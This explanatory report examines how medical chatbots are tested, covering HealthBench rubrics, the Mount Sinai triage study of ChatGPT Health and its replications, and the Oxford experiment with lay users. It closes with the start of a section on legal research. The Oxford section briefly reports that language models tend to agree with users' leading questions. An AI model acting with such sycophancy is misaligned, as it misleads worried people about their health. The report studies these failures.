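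Even with a perfectly neutral grader, OpenAI's models may score well partly because their answers reflect what OpenAI's physicians prefer. OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, and that their feedback both informs how ChatGPT answers and becomes criteria for evaluating it.

Small differences in score can also come from mistakes in running the test. OpenAI first published a score of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, then corrected it to 64.7 on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration. The 1.3-point correction is several times larger than GPT-6 Sol's 0.3-point lead over the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

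### Errors that no criterion covers

Physicians writing a rubric can't list every mistake a model might make. To test how much this matters, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and had another model insert one medical error into each while leaving the rest unchanged. They then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose, and its score was indistinguishable from the original's.

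Across HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the original answer and its altered copy most often tied. The researchers calculated how often the original won, counting a tie as half a win, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. The latter has only about two criteria per case, which leaves most of an answer unexamined.

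Most of these errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined a sample from HealthBench, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. The rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers could anticipate, such as under-triage (advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs).

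Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues regraded HealthBench answers with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM 5.2. The experiment doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. But its results mean that a rise in HealthBench scores is weak evidence that a model gives fewer wrong doses.

Looking up each claim works better. The researchers split answers into claims and searched for evidence on each, using 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. They caught a little over three-quarters of the planted errors, but also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those flags were false alarms or real mistakes by o3.

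OpenAI runs its own similar check, in which a model with web access looks for factual errors. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI found that the August GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rate was over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was roughly 60% lower. False alarms matter less in these comparisons if they affect both models equally. The results are better evidence of accuracy than the HealthBench scores, although they combine medicine with law and finance.

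OpenAI also monitors real conversations. In June it said the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate. With billions of health messages a week, even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million or more flawed answers.

### Guidelines, records and patients

HealthBench Professional has a firmer medical basis than the criticism of the original test in *GAPS* might suggest. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the newer test's 1,135 criteria with published clinical guidelines. Excluding 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found support for about 89% of the rest, or 86% on a cautious estimate. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria. An answer that satisfies the rubric will therefore usually agree with accepted medicine on the points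 the rubric covers, but this doesn't show whether a patient who follows it gets better.

In 2026, independent researchers built tests that address some of these weaknesses. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and it gives no credit to an answer that falls short of a threshold of 10. *WHBench* imposes extra penalties for safety failures, so good advice elsewhere in an answer does less to offset them. *PhysicianBench* goes beyond conversation and has a model carry out 100 tasks in electronic health records, which a panel of 11 physicians reviewed. Software checks what the model changed in the record, so the model gets no credit for describing the right order without placing it.

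None of these tests involves patients. HealthBench fixes the user's side of the conversation in advance, so a model can't lose points because a person left out a symptom or misread the reply. No one follows the advice either, so the test can't measure whether people who needed a hospital went to one.

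## Independent tests of whether ChatGPT Health spots emergencies

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it could tell an emergency from a minor complaint. Their study appeared in Nature Medicine on February 23, 2026. Its best-known result is that ChatGPT Health failed to tell the patient to go to the emergency room in 52% of emergencies. The figure is correct, but it is based on 64 answers about two illnesses, asthma and a complication of diabetes.

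### How the study worked

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 vignettes, which are short made-up descriptions of a patient. The vignettes covered 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, with two versions of each case. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs.

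The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants. The patient was a man or a woman, and either Black or of no stated race. In half the variants a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in half the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance or transport. ChatGPT Health gave 960 answers in total, each in a new conversation.

ChatGPT Health had to answer every prompt with one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now). It had to choose based only on the message, even if it would normally ask a question first.

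Three physicians independently set the right answers from clinical guidelines and agreed almost perfectly. They settled on one letter for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighboring letters for the rest. The main results use only the vignettes with one right answer.

| Right answer | Cases | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
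| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies missed (33 of 64) is about 40% to 63%. For the share of home cases given more urgent advice than necessary (83 of 128), it is about 56% to 73%. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the answers as independent, when 16 variants of one vignette are nearly the same question. A reviewer for the journal made this point, noting that the 960 tests are not really separate if the model's output hardly changes across the variants.

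Some of the over-triage looks like ordinary caution. ChatGPT Health advised too much care in 31 of 32 answers about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, which the physicians thought could be watched at home. It sent 22 of 32 patients with Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial weakness, to the emergency room. Sudden facial weakness can also be a sign of a stroke. In cases suited to home care, adding test results cut over-triage from 95.3% to 34.4%, but most people who type in a symptom have no test results to add.

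### The two emergencies

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is 93–94% and carbon dioxide is slightly high. The carbon dioxide is more worrying than the oxygen because people having an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers carbon dioxide. A raised level suggests the patient is tiring and can no longer breathe enough.

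Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that ChatGPT Health described the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, then reassured the patient, who was "still speaking in full sentences." It chose option C in 13 of 16 answers with test results and in 15 of 16 without them. Its explanations were often more urgent than that option. One called the patient's condition "unstable" and said that it "needs prompt treatment," which might have sent some readers to a hospital that evening. But a patient who read only the recommendation would have learned that waiting a day or two was acceptable.

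The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone. When it also had lab results, it chose C in 5 of 16 answers. It had correctly identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis, but treated the patient's stable vital signs as reassuring. The researchers consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency.

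Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. When a reviewer objected to the small sample, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Including these, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. The reviewer concluded that the model "performs better than originally presented" in emergencies and asked the researchers to acknowledge that more testing was needed.

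The 52% excludes borderline cases, which made up half of the original study, so they did not inflate it. Excluding them left few emergencies to count. Twelve of the 30 original cases, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the stomach, had C or D as acceptable answers. ChatGPT Health's answers to those cases were within the accepted range 99.5% of the time, but it could have stayed within that range by always choosing C.

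### Relatives, race and obstacles to care

Reassurance from a friend or relative changed some answers in the borderline cases. ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included such a remark and in 3.3% when it did not (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds ratio overstates the practical effect. Only 21 of all 40 changed answers moved toward less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In the urgent cases with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common when someone played the symptoms down (13.4% against 17.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

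The study found no statistically significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but it was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 urgent cases when the patient was Black and 16 of 112 when the prompt did not mention race. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, which is compatible with anything from about half the odds of under-triage for Black patients to more than seven times the odds. The counts were also 19 for women and 16 for men.

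### Alerts for people thinking of suicide

ChatGPT Health could show a "Help is available" banner linking to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. In the original test, the banner appeared in all 16 answers to a patient who had thought about a method of suicide, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal lab results, which don't indicate the risk of suicide.

The researchers then tested five more cases. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and 10 of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. It appeared in 23 of 32 answers to a patient who had suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, but never appeared for two of the three patients who had thought of a method.

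Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk." The full counts support a weaker claim. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. Mount Sinai also refers to "specific plans for self-harm," whereas the researchers described these patients to the reviewers as having "fleeting thoughts" of a method. The alerts were clearly unreliable and bore no sensible relation to risk, but showing a true inversion would take more than one or two cases.

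Counting banners also leaves out what the replies advised. *Large language models for late-life depression* assessed the replies and found that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases, Google's Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Such failures could affect many people, because more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics.

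### Did the four letters cause the errors?

OpenAI welcomed research on AI in health care but said the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving one recommendation from one prompt. Gizmodo reported the related argument that follow-up questions can change the risk assessment, and that safety improvements were still coming.

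Reviewers had raised much the same objections with Ramaswamy and colleagues, who replied that a fixed format made answers comparable and let them vary one factor at a time. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. They answered the objection that people in an emergency call 911 by arguing that some will ask a chatbot instead, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals.

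Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Their first experiment seemed to vindicate OpenAI. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter as the answer and the other allowing a free reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its letter answers and all of its free replies. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 of 25 letter answers and all 25 free replies. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

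An early version of their paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage errors. They dropped that claim because the result did not hold for the Mount Sinai vignettes. They gave all 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, in four formats. For two of the formats, they rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as graders and converted the free-text replies into letter answers. The table shows how often the six models together sent the patient to the emergency room, with a range where the two graders disagreed.

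| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free reply | Patient's words, free reply | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
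| Emergencies missed | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

On these cases the models missed more emergencies when they could reply freely, so having to answer with a letter cannot be the general cause of the errors. But many of the misses in free replies are debatable. For the asthma case that gave only symptoms, the models typically advised going to an urgent care clinic or emergency room that day, within hours. The scale has no letter for same-day care, and the graders put this advice under C, the same letter as advice to wait two days. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated two such replies safe and thought C was the appropriate level.

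That physician also disagreed with the Mount Sinai team about whether the asthma case is an emergency. One doctor's opinion does not outweigh that of three who worked from guidelines, but the 52% figure depends heavily on this case, and the argument for D is weaker without the carbon dioxide reading.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the Mount Sinai error rates are a lower bound. Over all 60 vignettes, models that had to choose a letter did slightly better with the patient's words (84.4%) than with the original prompt (81.8%). However, the rewrites kept all the facts, and real patients leave some out.

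OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is still unresolved. In 60% of the free replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, but the experiment ended before the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important experiment missing from this literature, including their own work, is one in which the patient gives scripted answers.

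### Newer models and other chatbots

Later tests found fewer missed emergencies than the Mount Sinai study did, and a lot of over-triage. None of them establishes how well the current Health in ChatGPT would perform. Mount Sinai's log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health in January as GPT-5 mini, a small model, and OpenAI has since replaced it more than once.

The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is the closest comparison, although it tested six newer models directly rather than through the health product and covered only the baseline variant of each vignette. Four of the 60 baseline prompts described emergencies, and ChatGPT Health had missed one of them, the asthma case with test results. The newer models got that case right all 12 times but usually missed the version with symptoms alone. Across all 60 prompts, they were barely more accurate than ChatGPT Health had been (81.8%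 against 80.0%).

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) put the full set of 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before answering. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Mount Sinai study. OpenEvidence missed 12.5% of emergencies, all in prompts without test results, and reassuring remarks had no detectable effect on its advice. But it rated 68.0% of the home cases as too urgent, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did, and declined to choose an urgency level in 65 answers.

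Chatbots have fewer measurements to rely on in mental health emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising the patient to get assessed within 24–48 hours. Much as in the asthma case, the explanations often described a patient who was deteriorating badly, then justified a delay by the absence of a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent.

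Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which fits the idea that they differ mostly in how readily they rate a case as urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked this by adjusting each model's cutoffs between the four levels. On reworded versions of the same cases, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no model caught fewer emergencies. So the models can rank these patients by urgency better than their raw answers suggest, though the adjustment has not been tested on new cases.

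The researchers also repeated the test without defining the four levels, asking only for a sentence of advice. The models caught 96.2% of emergencies, against 94.4% with the letters, so the format made little difference here. A newer model did not always help, as GPT-5.4 caught the same share of emergencies as GPT-5. Language models wrote both the vignettes and the patients' messages, which may make the cases tidier than real ones. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.

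### What the rates would mean for 1,000 users

The 52% figure is the average of an 87.5% miss rate for asthma and a 15.6% miss rate for ketoacidosis. The two count equally because the researchers wrote one case of each. Real users would have a different mix of the two conditions, which would change the average.

Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT Health about a symptom and 20 of them (2%) have an emergency. The 2% and the mixes below are illustrative assumptions. The miss rates come from the Mount Sinai study.

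| What the 20 emergencies are | Expected number missed |
|---|---|
| All asthma attacks like the one in the study | 17.5 |
| Half asthma, half ketoacidosis | 10.3 |
| All ketoacidosis | 3.1 |
| 15 textbook emergencies, the other 5 split evenly between asthma and ketoacidosis | 2.6 |
| All textbook emergencies | 0 |

The same chatbot could miss anywhere from none to nearly all of the emergencies, depending on who uses it. Even in the second row, which reproduces the study's 52%, the missed emergencies involve about 1% of all users. If only 5 of the 1,000 users had an emergency, every number in the table would fall by three-quarters.

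Over-triage affects far more people. If 600 of the 1,000 could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health would advise about 389 of them to get care they don't need, or about 572 if none had test results. Even if all 20 emergencies were asthma attacks, needless referrals would outnumber missed emergencies by about 22 to 1. Needless referrals are usually much less harmful, but they cost patients money and take up doctors' time.

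The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives some idea of other tools' error rates in practice. It found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. In one of the studies, 14 of 126 assessments (11%) were not urgent enough, and none of these involved life-threatening symptoms. The comparable Mount Sinai figure is 9% of the 480 answers for which only one triage letter was correct. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributed to the AI.

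People also do not always follow the advice. In another of those studies, 53% of the patients whose symptoms the tool rated as an emergency did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

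## What happens when ordinary people ask a chatbot about symptoms

Most triage tests give the model a full description of the patient and score its recommendation. At home, a layperson chooses what to type, reads the reply and decides what to do, and any of these steps can go wrong. In an experiment led by the University of Oxford, three chatbots named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases when tested on their own, but people using the same chatbots did so in less than 35%.

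### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined being the patient, whose condition ranged from a cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

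The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

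| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, people given a chatbot named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate a little below half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, people chose the right level 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and they tended to underestimate the urgency.

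On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgment. That is fair for naming an illness, but the experiment found no such advantage in deciding where to go for care. That decision usually matters more, because a person with gallstones can get to the right clinic without knowing what the illness is.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users would do better. One of the study's co-authors, a family doctor, argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But a study that gives vignettes directly to a model can't settle this, because the failures in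 the Oxford study arose in the interaction between the model and the person.

### Where the right answer got lost

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models worked alone. Many participants then left it out of their final answers. This second loss, of more than 30 percentage points, was larger than the first, although missing information gets most of the attention.

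The first loss came largely from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 people began with only part of the relevant information, though 7 of them added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about all three, because patients often don't know which details matter.

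Small omissions could change the advice. Two people described the brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o as a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed, though the researchers present the different advice as inconsistency. The first message still warranted concern, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started.

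The second loss came when participants had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, offers an explanation. Laypeople are not trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another, so they have little independent basis for checking the chatbot's answers.

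A more recent model can leave users with the same problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests triage advice for patients, gives the example of a person who typed "I feel dizzy" to GPT-5.5 in May 2026. A layperson could not easily tell from the reply what to do right away. The message didn't say whether the person had other symptoms or had skipped a meal. Dizziness with weakness on one side of the body calls for an ambulance, while brief dizziness after a skipped meal may need only food and rest.

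People can also steer a chatbot toward the answer they hope for. Several Oxford participants asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot might accurately reply that stress can cause headaches, which a worried person can easily take as a diagnosis. Language models also tend to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy and makes leading questions riskier. One more careful participant held back a symptom and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation back to the right answer.

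None of the participants had the symptoms they were asking about, so they had only the written scenario to go on. A real patient could check, for example, whether the pain is on the left or the right. This difference may have made the chatbots look worse than they would in real use. But a real patient may also be frightened or in pain, which the researchers acknowledge their scenarios leave out.

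Tests without human users did not predict these failures. On medical licensing exam questions about the same illnesses, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores in each scenario were unrelated to people's scores. Tests with simulated patients may therefore miss mistakes that real people make.

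### Chatbots that ask questions first

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), concludes from the Oxford results that chatbots must get much better at asking for what patients leave out. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is designed for that kind of conversation. Google has run the largest test of this approach, with people who had real symptoms.

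*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user guide the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. Each chatbot listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a doctor.

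All four chatbots that asked questions were more accurate than the one that did not, by 28% on average. The two that followed the medical interview included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can apparently take a useful history without a script, but it has to be told to take one.

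In 517 cases, doctors read the same conversations and wrote their own lists. Other doctors, who did not know who had written each list, judged the chatbots' lists more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). The chatbots' advantage was greatest when the doctors who wrote the lists were unsure of their own diagnosis. However, those doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the comparison covers only part of what a doctor does in a consultation.

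The reported diagnoses are also a weak standard for judging accuracy. Fewer than one in ten participants reported one, some may have misremembered it, and those with a long-standing illness may have described it knowledgeably. Accuracy was similar (72.6%) in a second group from a general survey panel, so the result probably isn't peculiar to people who wear fitness trackers.

The Google experiment addresses only the first of the two losses in the Oxford study. It shows that asking questions helps a chatbot produce a better list of possible conditions, but it did not test whether people picked the right condition from that list or went to the right place for care. A list of five possibilities could make the choice harder.

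People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with both an ordinary Gemini chatbot and a version trained to ask for context. They rated the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. This counters the commercial objection that users would lose patience. Google employees conducted both studies, on Google's own models.

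### Satisfaction and preparation

A user's satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. In the Oxford experiment, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they made no better decisions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident."

Laypeople and experts also judge the same answers differently. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT incomplete descriptions of symptoms, like those a patient might type. Experts and non-experts both considered the answer correct in 31% of 94 cases, and the two groups agreed with each other 34% of the time. A layperson's judgment that an answer is correct is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

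The case for chatbots is stronger when a doctor will see the patient soon. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults used either a plain chatbot or one that followed a set procedure. The second chatbot took the patient's history, explained what to expect, helped write a ranked list of questions for the doctor and produced a summary. In surveys afterward, its users reported being 16.8% better prepared.

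Both groups used a chatbot, so the gain is from the procedure, and the study doesn't show whether a plain chatbot is better than a sheet of paper. Patients may also feel prepared without having a better appointment. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. Still, preparation is a safer use than self-diagnosis because the doctor can correct a wrong idea before the patient acts on it. But it doesn't help people who can't get an appointment.

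### What people do with the advice

Most of these experiments end when the person closes the chat. Breda and colleagues followed up after two weeks, but only to ask for a diagnosis. The ChatGPT experiment with incomplete descriptions did not measure delayed treatment either. None of them shows how often a chatbot leads someone to skip or postpone a doctor's visit.

There are signs that people who ask AI about symptoms sometimes delay seeing a doctor. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* described using AI before they had a diagnosis, to judge how serious a problem was and to manage it themselves in the meantime. That is sensible for a cold but dangerous for a slow stomach bleed. Breda and colleagues cite search-engine research in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for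 it. This is a correlation, and the missing visits may have been unnecessary.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm, in which a 60-year-old American man poisoned himself with sodium bromide. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He came to the hospital convinced that a neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

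The blood test confirmed the poisoning, and the case shows that a person can come to serious harm after acting on what he understood a chatbot to say. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the same model can give different answers in different conversations.

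Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have correctly answered the question he typed, and the answer may have been dangerous only because he meant food. Even a full transcript would not show whether he would have found the same idea through a web search. A single case also does not show how common such harm is among hundreds of millions of users.

To learn that, researchers would have to compare what people do with and without a chatbot. Advisory Board (2026) quotes John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, who wants a controlled trial showing that "the benefits outweigh the harms" before companies release such products. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that trials on a useful scale are feasible. It covered 179 physicians and about 17,700 completed visits, randomly assigned some patients access to a chatbot, and used medical records to track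 later behavior. It also randomized the physicians, so researchers can detect whether doctors who see chatbot users start to treat their other patients differently.

### A web search, a long wait or no care

A chatbot can be worse than a doctor and still be better than what a person would otherwise have used. The most direct evidence on web search comes from the Oxford control group, which was better at naming conditions than the people using chatbots and about equally good at choosing care. But many people in that group ended up on the National Health Service's website, which is free, written for patients and tied to the services they were choosing between. Someone who lands on a forum or a supplement seller's page may do much worse. Search engines have also changed since 2024, when AI-written summaries at the top of the results were still uncommon, so people who search now often read an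 AI answer too.

Search engines return scattered, conflicting pages and can give prominence to severe but unlikely diseases, which feeds health anxiety. A chatbot can combine the information into one explanation and adapt it to the details a person gives. People can also use older symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions, but their quality varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that these checkers' accuracy in advising people where to seek care ranged from 11.5% to about 90%.

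A Chinese trial set out to compare search with newer models. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the researchers planned to enroll 6,360 people, who would each read one of 48 vignettes, guess the diagnosis and the level of care, and then answer again after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek chatbot. The first guess shows how people do without help, which the Oxford design could not isolate. The trial ended in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, contains no results. The exclusion rules could also favor the chatbot, because they remove DeepSeek users who finish in under six minutes but search users only if they finish in under three, so more hasty participants would remain in the search group.

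No experiment described here compared a chatbot with waiting weeks for an appointment or with getting no care. That comparison matters because people often ask chatbots about symptoms when no doctor is available. *CARE-Bench* cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms became more common in the evening, when most clinics are closed.

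The same chatbot could help one population and harm another. Suppose 100 people need care, and a chatbot wrongly reassures 10% of those who would have seen a doctor and persuades 25% of the rest to go. If 60 would have gone without it, the chatbot keeps 6 away and sends 10 others, so 4 more people get care. If 90 would have gone, it keeps 9 away and sends only 2 or 3, so 6 or 7 fewer get care. These rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown. The 25% might be much lower among people who can't afford or find a doctor, since advice to see one is of little use to them.

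## How Astra for Law finds and cites legal sources, and how often it is right

In OpenAI's launch test, Astra for Law gave completely correct answers to 54% of legal research questions. The other answers each had at least one flaw, which could range from a missing statute to a wrong conclusion.

### From the client's facts to a cited answer

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, publishes a sample question that shows what such research involves. A Virginia trucking company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to it for 60 months. The cooling systems failed four months after delivery. The manufacturer agreed to repair them under warranty, then went bankrupt. The lease requires the trucking company to keep paying even if it has a legal defense. Can it stop paying anyway, and is the finance company responsible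 for the trailers?

The answer to both questions is no, because the lease is a finance lease under Virginia's commercial code. The finance company only supplies the money, so the client must keep paying even if the goods fail. The lease qualifies partly because the client received a copy of the purchase contract before signing. A lawyer who leaves out that detail could get an analysis of the wrong kind of lease.

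Astra for Law then searches an index of American case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions. The index covers more than 230 million web addresses, according to Riley, and OpenAI adds sources daily. The cases come from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, which also makes it available in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal.

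A search can miss a case that is in the index. Courts call the payment term in this lease a "hell or high water" clause, and a search for broken trailers might not find the opinions that use that phrase. The lawyer may not notice, because an answer that omits the controlling case can look as complete as one that includes it.

Next the model has to select the right passages. A long court opinion usually sets out the losing side's arguments and may include a dissent. If the model takes its passage from either, it will cite a real case for something the court did not decide. This error is harder to catch than an invented case because the lawyer has to read the opinion to find it.

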